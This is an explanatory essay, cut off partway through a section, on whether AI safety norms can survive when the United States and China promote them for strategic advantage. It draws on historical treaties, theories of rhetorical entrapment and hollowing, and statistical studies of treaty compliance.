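# Can AI safety norms survive when states promote them for strategic advantage?

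## What does it mean to promote a norm for strategic advantage?

International norms are shared expectations about how states ought to behave, such as that they should not use poison gas, fire on medics, or take a neighbour's land by force. Campaigners and international bodies propose many of these norms. Governments propose others, often for more than one reason. A rule can make everyone safer even if the state proposing it wants to weaken a rival. Governments are now proposing norms for artificial intelligence (AI), and the two whose agreement matters most, the United States and China, are competing to build it. Each has reason to question the other's motives. The history of older norms can help show how such doubts affect a rule and whether a useful rule can survive them.

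The Declaration of Paris is an early and unusually clear case. Seven European powers signed it on 16 April 1856, at the end of the Crimean War. It outlawed privateering, the practice of licensing privately owned ships to capture enemy merchant vessels. It also protected neutral trade by barring warships from seizing enemy goods on a neutral ship, or neutral goods on an enemy ship, unless the goods were contraband. A blockade counted only if it really closed the coast (*Paris, Declaration of*). Britain seemed to lose by this, since it had claimed wide rights over neutral shipping for centuries. Jan Martin Lemnitzer's *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013) explains that Britain signed, and then lobbied the rest of the world to join, because it was trading those rights for the end of privateering, which the United States planned to use in any war with Britain.

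The United States refused to join the declaration, objecting that a country without a strong navy needed privateers. Virtually all other states did join, according to a note on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. The declaration closed most of the world's ports to privateers, which ended the practice even without American agreement. Lemnitzer's book *Power, Law and the End of Privateering* (2014) calls the treaty an "aggressive and successful British move". The treaty also benefited neutral merchants.

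### The terms

The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The National Intelligence Council, a US government body that assesses long-range trends, defines norms more plainly in *The Future of International Norms* as shared expectations about appropriate conduct. A norm may or may not be backed by a treaty. Unlike a habit, it carries a sense of obligation, so governments that break one usually feel they have to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of American officials explaining why they had to keep using landmines in Korea, which they would have had no need to do without a norm against mines. Such explanations are evidence that a norm can exist even when some states disobey it.

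An AI safety norm is a shared expectation that limits how dangerous AI is built, tested, released or used, such as the expectation that humans stay in charge of major military decisions. Such norms need not start with a proposal. Research by Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss on autonomous weapons, described in *Norms* (Dal Mastio and Panizza, 2026), found that norms can also grow out of how armed forces develop, test and deploy a technology, with little public debate.

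A norm entrepreneur is a person, group or state that campaigns for a new norm. Strategic promotion means campaigning for a norm mainly because it puts a heavier burden on rivals than on the promoter.

Compliance is behaviour that matches a commitment, whether or not the commitment caused it. A landlocked country complies with a ban on privateering without trying, so high compliance may be weak evidence that a norm changes behaviour. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, for example through inspections or satellite images. Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad, in this case mainly advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A government can impose these controls without anyone abroad agreeing that they are right, so they are not themselves norms, but they affect how other countries interpret that government's proposals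 for shared rules.

### How a norm grows

Finnemore and Sikkink, drawing mainly on women's suffrage and the laws of war, describe a life cycle of norms with three stages: emergence, a rapid spread that they call a "cascade", and internalisation. Different people drive each stage, for different reasons. Scholars had cited their article 3,578 times by April 2024, and much of the later research either builds on it or disputes its claims.

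A norm emerges when norm entrepreneurs, working from some organisation, persuade governments to take it up. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues then had to convince commanders that captured medics were not spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain people like Dunant without empathy, altruism or plain belief in an idea. Much of their work is framing, which means naming a practice in a way that changes how people see it. States usually also have to write the norm into specific rules before it can spread, so that everyone can tell what counts as a violation. (Women's suffrage spread without that step.)

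Adoption reaches a tipping point once enough states have accepted the norm, which Finnemore and Sikkink suggest rarely happens before about a third of all states have done so. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states, roughly a third of those then existing, to give women the vote, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on anti-personnel landmines reached 60 states, again about a third, in May 1997, and 124 signed the treaty that December. It also matters which states adopt the norm, because some are critical to achieving its purpose. A country that had never made or used landmines was not critical to banning them, but France and Britain, both producers, may well have been. A norm can still spread without every critical state, as the landmine ban did when the United States stayed out of the treaty.

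Finnemore and Sikkink offer these conditions tentatively and admit that nobody had a theory of why tipping happens or when to expect it. The one-third figure also fits poorly where only a few states have the relevant capability. If the United States and China both ignored a norm on the most powerful AI systems, the norm would fail even if sixty other countries supported it.

After the tipping point, governments adopt the norm even when nobody at home is demanding it. States that already follow it press the others with praise, censure, sanctions and rewards, while international organisations and campaign networks monitor compliance. The holdouts can give way without believing in the norm. They do so partly for legitimacy, including legitimacy with their own citizens, who compare their government with others, and partly because they want to belong and their leaders want others to think well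 of them.

In the last stage, the norm becomes a habit and people stop debating it. Lawyers, soldiers, doctors and officials absorb it in their training and build it into routine. Few people now debate whether women should vote, for example. Many norms never reach this stage, and the model does not require them to.

Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, object that the scheme treats a norm's meaning as fixed once states have adopted it. They add that it confines norm entrepreneurs to the early stages and neglects the possibility that a state, or a president inside one, can be an entrepreneur. The neglect of states matters here because strategic promoters are usually states, and altruism is unlikely to be a state's main motive. Wunderlich (2020), in *Rogue States as Norm Entrepreneurs*, quotes the political scientist Jeffrey Checkel's complaint about "a tendency to view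 norm entrepreneurs as heroes". Her study found that Iran, which American governments have long treated as a norm breaker, behaved in many respects like a norm entrepreneur.

Finnemore and Sikkink do allow for calculation. They use the term "strategic social construction" for cases where people calculate the best way to change what others want. In game theory terms, the players maximise their own payoffs by changing everyone else's. In their examples, the campaigner believes in the norm and is calculating only about methods. In strategic promotion, the promoter's goal is calculating too. The theory can be extended to this case fairly easily, because they already accept that following a norm is often in a state's own interest.

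*A Rhetorical Approach to Norm Change* (2025) argues that actors often enter debates about norms to win acceptance for their own interpretation, but cannot impose it, because a norm exists only insofar as others share it. Britain could want privateering abolished for its own reasons, but it still needed a text that neutral traders would also want.

### What a promoter can gain

The historian John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), describes how a state can build advantage into an agreement. It can seek stricter limits on its adversary than on itself. Or it can seek equal limits on weapons that happen to suit the adversary better, in which case nothing in the text need look self-serving. The possible gains are various:

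- Freezing a lead: in the naval treaty of 1922 the United States held Japan to six tons of battleship for every ten of its own.
- Removing a cheap weapon that helps the weak: Britain did this to the United States in 1856.
- Banning what one no longer needs: the United States renounced germ weapons in 1969, when its officials saw little use for them beside a nuclear arsenal.
- Raising rivals' costs: once American law forbade American firms to bribe foreign officials, Washington pressed other governments to bind their firms too.
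- Splitting a rival's alliance: before 1856 the United States had itself tried to use maritime law to divide Britain from France, as Lemnitzer recounts in *‘Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us’*.
- Gaining standing: Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that Japan endorsed refugee norms more readily than Germany did because it felt insecure about its place as a political leader.

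Unlike the other advantages listed, a state can gain standing without a rival losing anything. We include it because it also gives a government a reason, largely unrelated to a rule's merits, to promote that rule.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* gives several reasons why a rival might sign an agreement that the other side promotes for strategic advantage. The rival may misjudge the deal, or its leader may be weak at home and need an agreement, which is how some observers read Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions in the 1980s. Often the two sides gain different things. Japan accepted the lower naval ratio in 1922, but the United States promised in return not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan with a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia. Or each government may expect to come out ahead in the long run, though one of them will be wrong. Both sides can therefore be self-serving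 in agreeing to a rule and still have good reason to accept it.

### Inferring the motive

Nobody can observe a motive directly. Finnemore and Sikkink say the same of norms, interests and threats, for which all the evidence is indirect. The best evidence comes from archives, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 shows how much they can change our understanding of a state's motives. The treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles and gave the United States and the Soviet Union equal numbers of bases. Historians paid little attention to whether the United States had sought an advantage in the treaty, because the final numbers were equal.

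According to Maurer's account of the internal record, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted twelve missile-defence sites because they believed American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviets could build. In August 1969 the Senate funded the first phase only because the vice-president broke a tie. Doubting that Congress would pay for more than two sites, Laird and Packard came to support strict limits, which would hold the Soviets to the same low level. Then senators seemed more willing to fund sites, and by 1971 the Defense Department was demanding four American sites for every Soviet one. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, concluded that Moscow would accept only equality. The State Department had wanted low limits all along, but because it thought missile defences made war more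 likely.

The disagreement extended to verification. Officials who wanted stability favoured a complete ban that covered testing, because cheating would have been much harder to hide. Laird's side preferred to accept a higher risk of Soviet cheating so that American testing could continue. Its allies in the government also insisted on a clause that let either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. The resulting terms, which read as a technical compromise, were partly a way to keep withdrawal possible.

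However, documents on the Soviet side of these negotiations remain scarce, and a government weighing an AI proposal this year will not have its rival's internal memos. Sometimes a strategist explains the reasoning publicly. In *Arms Control Among Rivals*, Maurer (2021) advises Washington to avoid limiting weapons in which it has a decisive lead, seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate, and accept an adversary's advantage in weapons it does not want to compete in.

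Outsiders can look for a strategic motive by asking who a proposal would disadvantage. If a state's proposals never limit the areas where it is strong, its motive is probably strategic. This test is far from conclusive, because a sincere government might also start with the concessions it finds easiest.

A promoter gives stronger evidence of sincerity when it gives up something valuable to bind itself to the norm. Political scientists call this a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere state would be unlikely to make the same sacrifice. In 1856, Britain gave up rights it had defended for centuries, though its purpose was still to disarm the United States. The sacrifice was good evidence that Britain meant to keep the rule, but not that its motive was unselfish.

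Most motives are mixed. Governments are coalitions, as the quarrel over missile defence shows, and officials can support the same clause for opposite reasons. A single official can also hold both reasons, as Kissinger did in a May 1969 memo when he hoped for an agreement that "preserves 'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Seeking an edge isn't necessarily cynical. Someone who thinks aggressive states cause wars may honestly believe that keeping peaceable states ahead prevents war, and most governments consider their own state peaceable. Reasons also change over time. By the 1980s, campaigners for nuclear disarmament had embraced the ABM Treaty as a basis for deep cuts in weapons, while some officials in the Reagan administration wanted to get rid of it.

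### Two predictions

If norms spread as Finnemore and Sikkink describe, the promoter's motive should stop mattering once a rule is established. Governments that join a norm cascade are responding to their peers, and once the norm is internalised, hardly anyone asks where it came from. E-IR's *Deliberation and Strategic Action* gives the example of European organisations that took up the protection of national minorities because they feared that conflicts inside states would spill across borders. Self-interest brought about a change that moral appeals had failed to produce. A government may even be held to a principle it first invoked for convenience, which scholars call rhetorical entrapment. On this view, a rule with selfish origins should bind states about as well as any other, even after it stops serving the state that proposed it.

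The competing prediction is that a norm weakens when states suspect the promoter's motives. In Dal Mastio and Panizza's account, actors comply when they expect others to comply and to approve of compliance. Suspicion weakens that expectation. Maurer writes that many advocates of advantage see agreements as tools "to be concluded and discarded as convenient". A government that believes its rival thinks this way has a reason to prepare for the rule to be abandoned, perhaps by cheating first. New norms should suffer most, because they still depend on persuasion and a distrusted promoter will find it hard to persuade others.

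Evidence for the second prediction would be states that broke a rule, or refused to join it, because of who was promoting it and why, and that would probably have kept the same rule had it come from someone else. Cheating or a norm's failure is not enough, because either can have other causes. Germany and Japan both cheated on naval limits between the world wars, but both had expansionist aims that would have tempted them to cheat under almost any treaty. China's campaign for a norm of state control over the internet largely failed, but Dal Mastio and Panizza cite research that attributes this to weaknesses in the norm itself, which was contested inside China and offered no coherent alternative to foreign approaches.

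## How can a norm bind states that took it up for selfish reasons?

When a government defends its interests by appealing to a principle, others can later cite that principle against it. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig built a theory on this observation in *The Community Trap* (2001). He calls the strategic use of norm-based arguments "rhetorical action", which can lead to the "rhetorical entrapment" of those it is used against. A government endorses a principle, perhaps sincerely and perhaps because doing so requires no sacrifice. Later the principle conflicts with its interests. Other governments or activists, who may have selfish reasons of their own, point out that its conduct no longer matches its words. Rejecting the principle openly would damage its standing with people whose good opinion it needs, so it stops objecting and goes along.

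In this sequence, critics can silence the opposition without changing anyone's mind. Schimmelfennig expects a sincere government to give way out of shame and an insincere one to give way because it worries about its reputation.

### The European Union's eastern enlargement

Schimmelfennig used the theory to explain why the European Community, which became the European Union (EU) in 1993, offered membership to the former communist countries of central and eastern Europe even though most of its members had reasons not to. In the early 1990s only three of the twelve members (Britain, Denmark and Germany) wanted an early and firm commitment. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland benefited most from the common budget and would have had to share it with poorer newcomers. France had reason to fear that the newcomers would side with Germany. The applicants couldn't force the members to admit them,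 because trade between the two sides made up roughly 40 to 65 per cent of most applicants' total trade but averaged no more than 5 per cent of the members' external trade.

The association agreements the two sides began to conclude in December 1991 reflected this imbalance. They offered freer trade, but the Community went on protecting agriculture, textiles, coal and steel, where the applicants could compete. The agreements mentioned membership only as the applicants' own goal. Yet in June 1993 the members' leaders agreed in Copenhagen that the associated countries would join, and in March 1998 they opened negotiations with the first five. All ten applicants had joined by 2007. The supporters of enlargement had not compensated its opponents for agreeing, since the negotiations opened before anyone could calculate what the necessary budget reforms would cost.

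The applicants could still cite the Community's own past statements. Its founding treaty let "any European state" apply for membership, and its leaders had regularly spoken of a united continent. During the Cold War these statements committed the Community to little, because no communist country was going to apply. After 1989 the new governments treated them as sincere. A Hungarian minister argued that the Community had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons and should do so again. Jacques Delors, president of the Commission (the Community's executive), complained about "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" from governments that opposed trade concessions on Monday.

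Some supporters of enlargement promoted it for strategic reasons. Germany stood to gain more than any other member from trade with the east, although its foreign minister denied acting out of national interest. Observers generally attributed British enthusiasm to the Conservative governments' hope that a larger Community would be less closely integrated. France and others argued that admitting new members might hinder closer integration, which was a fair objection to Britain's position. But Germany and the Commission had wanted both enlargement and closer integration from the start, so the objection did not apply to them. Suspicion of Britain's motives did the proposal little harm while more credible supporters were making the same case.

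The opponents had few other replies. They could not reject the principle without disowning the values their own membership was based on. They could say that the applicants weren't ready, which was true at the time, but nobody was proposing to admit them at once. Supporters asked for a series of small steps, each hard to refuse, and each step made a later refusal more embarrassing. According to the memoirs of his adviser Hubert Védrine, President Mitterrand found it morally awkward to keep resisting. In 1991 France signed treaties with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia that supported their hopes of joining, while still obstructing any commitment by the Community as a whole. The Hungarian prime minister then said publicly that he trusted Mitterrand's word. At several summits, the reluctant governments fought harder over minor trade concessions than over the decision to admit new members.

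This evidence is suggestive, but Schimmelfennig worked from public documents and acknowledges that he cannot show directly that the opponents were moved by fear for their credibility. His main indicator is their silence, and a government might also keep quiet about a promise because it doesn't expect to have to honour it for years. *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024) notes that other scholars think self-interest can explain more of the outcome than he allows. In the paper's own debate about the theory, a similar difficulty arises with Ukraine, which became a candidate for EU membership in June 2022. Antoaneta Dimitrova finds that Ukraine's supporters relied heavily on arguments about shared values, but Russia had invaded four months earlier, which gave the members a strong security reason to agree.

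### The Helsinki effect

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is a harder test. The members of the European Community believed in the values that the applicants quoted at them, but the communist governments that signed the Act did not share those values. The Act was not legally binding, and its thirty-five signatories included the United States, the Soviet Union and almost every country in Europe. The Soviet government put up with passages on human rights to get the West to accept the borders that had emerged from the Second World War.

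The political scientist Daniel C. Thomas called what followed "the Helsinki effect" in a 2001 book. As Leuffen and Mounchid summarise his argument in *Bringing Rhetorical Action Back In*, dissidents measured their governments against the Act, and the criticism worked because those governments had publicly committed themselves to it. In Czechoslovakia, for instance, the dissidents who launched Charter 77 in January 1977 presented themselves as asking the state to keep its promises. Katzenstein (2021), in *Reverse-Rhetorical Entrapment*, describes a similar sequence in human rights campaigns generally. A government under criticism makes a gesture, such as signing a treaty, and advocacy groups then use it to press the government further.

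After Helsinki the process was slow. Communist governments imprisoned many dissidents and went on violating the Act for more than a decade. Economic failure and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had also weakened the regimes by the time they fell in 1989, and it is difficult to separate these causes. If the human rights passages had a large effect, it was mostly by helping people undermine the governments that had signed, and much less by making those governments comply. That history might make a government today more reluctant to sign an agreement.

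### Laws, careers and reputations

Entrapment depends on somebody making an accusation, but other mechanisms begin to work once a government carries out a rule. The government passes laws, funds an office and trains people to apply the rule, and those people then have jobs and habits that depend on it. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that this kind of professional training plays a large part in internalisation. Businesses also come to rely on the rule. If a government stops rationing foreign currency, importers sign contracts expecting to be able to pay their suppliers, and will object if the rationing returns. These mechanisms don't require officials or businesses to know why the government adopted the rule.

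A government often has to assemble some of this support before it can join a treaty. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, point out that a coalition for ratification has to include people who want to bind the government, as well as people who just like the policy. These supporters will be there to protest if the government later changes course. But a new government may care less about them. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) found that when a country's executive moved to the left or the right, the country's likelihood of keeping its international commitments on open capital markets also changed.

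A state that promotes a rule has an extra reason to keep it, because it fears looking hypocritical. If it breaks a limit it has spent years urging others to accept, critics can quote its past statements against it, and every other state has an excuse to break the limit too. Simmons and Hopkins add that breaking a treaty is more serious than departing from an ordinary policy statement, because it also violates the general principle that states keep their agreements.

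### Do these mechanisms work between rivals?

Entrapment requires an audience whose opinion the government values, a public record of the government's promises, and a rule clear enough that the government can't easily reinterpret it. In later work that Leuffen and colleagues quote, Schimmelfennig argues that a community's norms influence a decision more when governments make it in public. The slower mechanisms need time, and officials and businesses must be free to defend a rule against their own government. Fear of looking hypocritical restrains a government that promotes a norm only while it still wants others to follow that norm.

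These conditions can fail even inside the EU. In the debate that Leuffen and colleagues published, Sandra Lavenex argues that European governments have kept using the language of human rights while treating non-European refugees according to other interests, a practice she calls organised hypocrisy. Both sides of a dispute can also appeal to norms. When EU members argued in 2020 over a Covid-19 recovery fund, its supporters appealed to solidarity and the governments that wanted less spending appealed to the EU's treaties. Leuffen and Mounchid admit that it is hard to predict which norm will prevail in such a dispute.

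The United States and China do not belong to a community like the EU. Neither depends on the other's approval, and each can dismiss the other's criticism as hostile. But both want support from third countries and have to explain themselves at home. Thomas Risse, another contributor to the 2024 debate, argues that even autocrats must justify their policies to domestic and foreign audiences, so shaming may still have some effect on them.

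That effect depends on whether anyone can shame the government. American journalists, judges and legislators can hold their government to its word much more easily than their Chinese counterparts can. If both governments invoked the same principle for advantage, it would probably bind the American one first. Much military and technical work is also secret in both countries, so critics can't compare what the governments say about it with what they do.

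### Do treaties change what states do?

Case studies can show how a commitment might bind a state, but they give little evidence of how often it happens. High compliance doesn't prove that treaties bind states either, since states tend to sign treaties they already mean to keep. Political scientists have debated this problem in most detail for an obscure financial rule, Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreement. A government that accepts Article VIII promises to let residents use or buy currency freely for ordinary international payments, such as paying for imports. The IMF does not directly reward countries for signing or punish them for staying out, so any change in behaviour is more likely to come from the promise itself.

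Beth Simmons (2000) studied up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. In the raw data, signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for other countries. After controlling for economic conditions, she found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that signatories already differed from other states before they signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF generally urged a country to accept Article VIII only after it had removed most or all of its restrictions. Comparing signatories with other states therefore could not show how much of the difference between them was caused by signing.

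Her model makes the problem precise. A country signs when

$$z^* = \theta + w\gamma + \mu$$

is above zero. Here $\theta$ is a baseline, $w$ stands for things that researchers can measure and $\mu$ for things that they can't, such as a government's belief in free markets. A signatory restricts payments when

$$y^* = \alpha + x\beta + \varepsilon$$

is above zero, where $\varepsilon$ again covers whatever nobody has measured. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are negatively correlated, the hidden qualities that lead a country to sign also make it less likely to restrict payments, and an ordinary regression will credit the treaty with their effect. She estimated the correlation at −0.53 for signatories. With that taken into account, signing lowered the likelihood of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year of open payments and by almost nothing afterwards.

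Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens for governments that were going to behave well anyway. If she is right, signing does little to hold a state once the conditions that led it to sign have changed, which casts doubt on the theory that selfish beginnings don't matter.

Simmons and Hopkins replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A promise that requires some sacrifice will mostly attract governments that intend to keep it, and it may still bind them when an unexpected temptation arises. Good behaviour before signing may even be an effect of the treaty, if governments were preparing to comply. They also found that von Stein had included a variable that almost perfectly identified the signatories, which made her estimates unreliable. They calculated that allowing for hidden differences lowered her estimates by only about four percentage points. Most of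 the gap between her results and the original ones came from other choices, such as how to treat the time since a country's last restriction.

They then tried matching, which pairs each country that signed with a similar one that did not. They could match between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories, using each country's record of restrictions and a range of economic measures. They treated openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system as signs of political will. Signing reduced the likelihood of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1, so the true effect might have been small or very large. Matching also cannot correct for unmeasured differences, which was von Stein's original objection.

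Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, revisited the same dispute with a model that allowed for hidden differences between countries but made less rigid assumptions about their statistical form. They estimated that signing made signatories 5.9 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. This effect was smaller than the one Simmons had reported but lasted much longer, staying between about 5 and 10 points for a decade. They also estimated that signing would have had a larger effect, 10.5 points, on the countries that stayed out, which they take as evidence of screening.

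It therefore seems most plausible from the data that both sides were partly right. The effect is still modest, and Article VIII is a favourable case because banks and importers notice at once when a government blocks their payments.

*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, covers treaties in general. Hoffman describes the work in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. His team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They converted the results to a common statistical scale and pooled the 82 higher-quality studies. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian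 crises, maritime issues or security.

The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associated with an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they don't comply. If so, these governments signed for selfish reasons and were not later forced to comply.

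Outside trade and finance, enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body was the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is a problem for the theory of entrapment, because critics get their evidence from those procedures. If exposure often shamed governments into compliance, the procedures should have had some visible effect. Some of the apparent benefit of enforcement could again be von Stein's screening effect, since governments that intend to keep a treaty have less to fear from writing penalties into it.

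The team also found larger effects in studies that measured from the date of signing, much smaller ones from ratification, and none from the date a treaty came into force. They infer that the social pressures of negotiating and signing matter more than the legal process that follows. That would support entrapment as the explanation, rather than the slow growth of laws and professions. But countries may have changed course before they signed, as von Stein showed for Article VIII. If so, the effects measured from signing would include changes that had other causes.

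Failing to detect an effect does not prove there was none, and Poirier and Hoffman say the underlying research needs to improve. They report a tentative pattern in which treaties with fewer negotiating parties had larger effects, possibly because the parties had to weaken less of the text. An agreement between the United States and China would have two parties, the fewest possible, but the review covered only treaties with more than two.

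## How does distrust of the promoter's motives weaken a norm?

Rhetorical entrapment works only if the audience still takes the principle seriously. If people have mostly heard a principle from governments using it for their own ends, quoting it may no longer embarrass anyone. Johannes Scherzinger (2022), in *‘Acting under Chapter 7’*, calls this rhetorical hollowing and presents it as the opposite of entrapment. Governments keep appealing to a norm, but its force has eroded over time, so the appeal no longer improves their chances of getting what they want.

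### When words stop working

Scherzinger looked for both entrapment and hollowing in the UN Security Council, which can authorise military force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. He collected the Council's speeches and resolutions from 1995 to 2017, selected terms that might have either effect, and tested whether their use was associated with decisions to authorise force. Mentions of "human rights" were consistently associated with higher odds of authorisation, while mentions of "terrorism" were associated with lower odds. The result for "terrorism" goes beyond hollowing, since a hollow word should not change the odds, and Scherzinger suggests that some terms may backfire.

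The human rights result fits entrapment, since a government that has endorsed human rights may find it awkward to block a mission that invokes them. The terrorism result could mean that governments had used the word so freely that others stopped trusting it. A more mundane explanation is that governments often fight terrorist groups without asking the Council, by claiming self-defence or with the consent of the country concerned. Debates about terrorism would then lead to few authorisations, however sincere the speakers were. Scherzinger describes his study as exploratory, and word counts cannot show what listeners thought of a speaker's motives.

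The law on self-defence shows more clearly how self-serving use can damage a rule. The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force on their own initiative, and Article 51 makes a narrow exception for a state under armed attack. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway (2023) argues that the United States has claimed this exception ever more broadly, and that its claims have eroded the prohibition for other countries too. She allows that the United States may not have intended this. The damage also does not depend on anyone distrusting American motives, because other governments can copy the argument.

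As Stimmer explains in *The Politics of International Norms*, other governments can also reject a self-serving reading of a norm, so that it sets no precedent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States argued that it could use force in self-defence against a state that actively supported or willingly harboured the terrorists responsible. Stimmer finds that other states widely accepted both this argument and the resulting intervention in Afghanistan, and she counts this as a clarification of the norm. States did not agree about the invasion of Iraq. Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's former ambassador to the UN, told an official inquiry in 2009 that legal opinions still differed on whether the invasion was lawful and that no court could settle the matter.

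Hathaway and Stimmer may both be right about self-defence, because Stimmer measures a norm's strength by how far states share expectations about applying it. By that measure, a rule can become stronger even as it forbids less.

### Resisting a norm while appearing to accept it

A government that distrusts a norm rarely has to reject it openly. The political scientist Jennifer Dixon uses the term "rhetorical adaptation" for states using a norm's own language to resist pressure to comply with it. She distinguishes four forms, which a hypothetical example can illustrate: a rule that companies must test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

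- Disregard: the government lets companies release untested models and says nothing about the rule.
- Avoidance: it endorses the rule but describes its own models as something else, such as research prototypes, so that the rule doesn't apply to them.
- Interpretation: it agrees that the rule covers its models but reads "dangerous abilities" so narrowly that the checks it already makes are enough.
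- Signalling: it praises the rule and opens a testing institute, but gives the institute no power to delay a release.

The last three are hard to attack because the government says it agrees with its critics. The critics then have to argue about definitions and institutional powers, which attract much less attention than an open refusal.

One example is China's response to a Dutch proposal for a norm against state interference with the internet's "public core", the central equipment and protocols that keep it running. According to EU Cyber Direct's *How China promotes cyber sovereignty*, Chinese analysts have raised concerns about the norm without dismissing it. They have tried to shift its meaning towards state sovereignty, a principle that governments had already accepted, though such efforts do not always succeed.

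Suspicion of the Netherlands probably does not explain this, because a government that wants firm control over the internet on its own territory would have reason to dislike the norm whoever proposed it. Rhetorical adaptation is therefore poor evidence of distrust, but a state that does distrust the promoter can easily use it to join the agreement, avoid the embarrassment of refusing, and keep its freedom of action.

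### Which states hold back?

Realist scholars, who explain world politics mainly by power and security, have generally expected rivals to oppose arms control. The strategist Colin Gray called this the arms control paradox, meaning that states can reach agreement only when they don't need it. Tobias Risse (not Thomas Risse, who argues that even autocrats must justify their policies) thinks this is too simple in *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control* (2022). A limit on weapons restricts a threatened state, but it also restricts its rival, so a rivalry raises both the costs and the benefits of arms control.

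To test this, Risse and a student assistant read 1,178 resolutions on arms control that the UN General Assembly adopted between its 1994/95 and 2016/17 sessions. They judged whether each one strengthened or weakened arms control, then scored every country's vote. On a resolution that clearly strengthened it, a yes counted as 1, an abstention as 0.5 and a no as 0. They adjusted the scores for mixed resolutions and reversed them for the few that weakened arms control. Support was very high, averaging 0.939, partly because the Assembly adopts many resolutions by consensus. The United States had the lowest average, 0.808.

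Risse counted two states as rivals if they had a serious militarised relationship and were preparing for possible war. Having a rival made no measurable difference to a country's votes overall. The 90 per cent confidence interval, −0.004 to 0.002, excludes a fall of even 0.005, so a shortage of data does not explain the null result.

He then separated seven major powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia and the United States) from the other countries in an analysis of 159,423 votes by 169 countries. Lesser powers with a major-power rival scored 0.010 lower than other lesser powers, which amounts to a less favourable vote on about two resolutions in every hundred. Because nearly everyone votes yes, even a fall of half that size would move a country down five or six places in the ranking. Major powers with a major-power rival showed no significant change.

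Risse attributes the difference to who writes the rules. A major power can shape an agreement so that it restricts others more than itself, and can block one that doesn't. Its weaker rival therefore expects an agreement to restrict it without giving it much protection. When both rivals are major powers, each can stop the other from writing the agreement in its own favor. Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* reports the same finding and explanation from the article that grew out of this work.

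The negotiations on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, illustrate his point. Other governments met many American demands because they needed American support. North Korea then objected that there was "no balance between the interests of exporters and those of importers", and Iran complained that the treaty would benefit countries known for aggression.

A further test supports this reading. Major powers that had a weaker rival were more favourable to arms control by about 0.033, roughly three times the size of the fall among lesser powers. We would expect this if major powers saw arms control partly as a way to restrain weaker opponents, which makes the lesser powers' caution seem quite reasonable.

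The study is a limited test of distrust. A vote in the General Assembly is weak evidence of how a government will behave, even if, as Risse argues, states vote honestly there because resolutions do not bind them. Risse himself notes that Iran has championed nuclear disarmament while exploring a nuclear option. His results also cannot distinguish suspicion of a great power's motives from a correct judgement that the text is unfair. This matters because a fairer text would satisfy a state that objects to the terms, but might not satisfy one that expects the great power to cheat or abandon the agreement later.

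Another of Risse's studies comes closer to isolating the effect of the promoter's identity. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, democracies support limits on conventional weapons whoever initiates them, but support limits on nuclear weapons only when democracies take the lead. This pattern suggests that states pay more attention to who promotes a rule when the stakes are higher, though differences between the proposals might also explain it.

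The United States and China are both major powers, so these results give no reason to think that their rivalry alone would turn either against arms control. But seven countries are a small group to generalise from.

### Does hypocrisy cost a critic its audience?

A promoter that breaks its own rule should find it harder to rally people against others who break it. In August and September 2021, researchers tested this on 2,452 American adults. Each participant read two stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, a foreign government held refugees in brutal conditions and planned to deport them. The researchers chose the offending country at random from Russia, Turkey and Germany. In both stories, the United States condemned that country's actions and promised to punish it.

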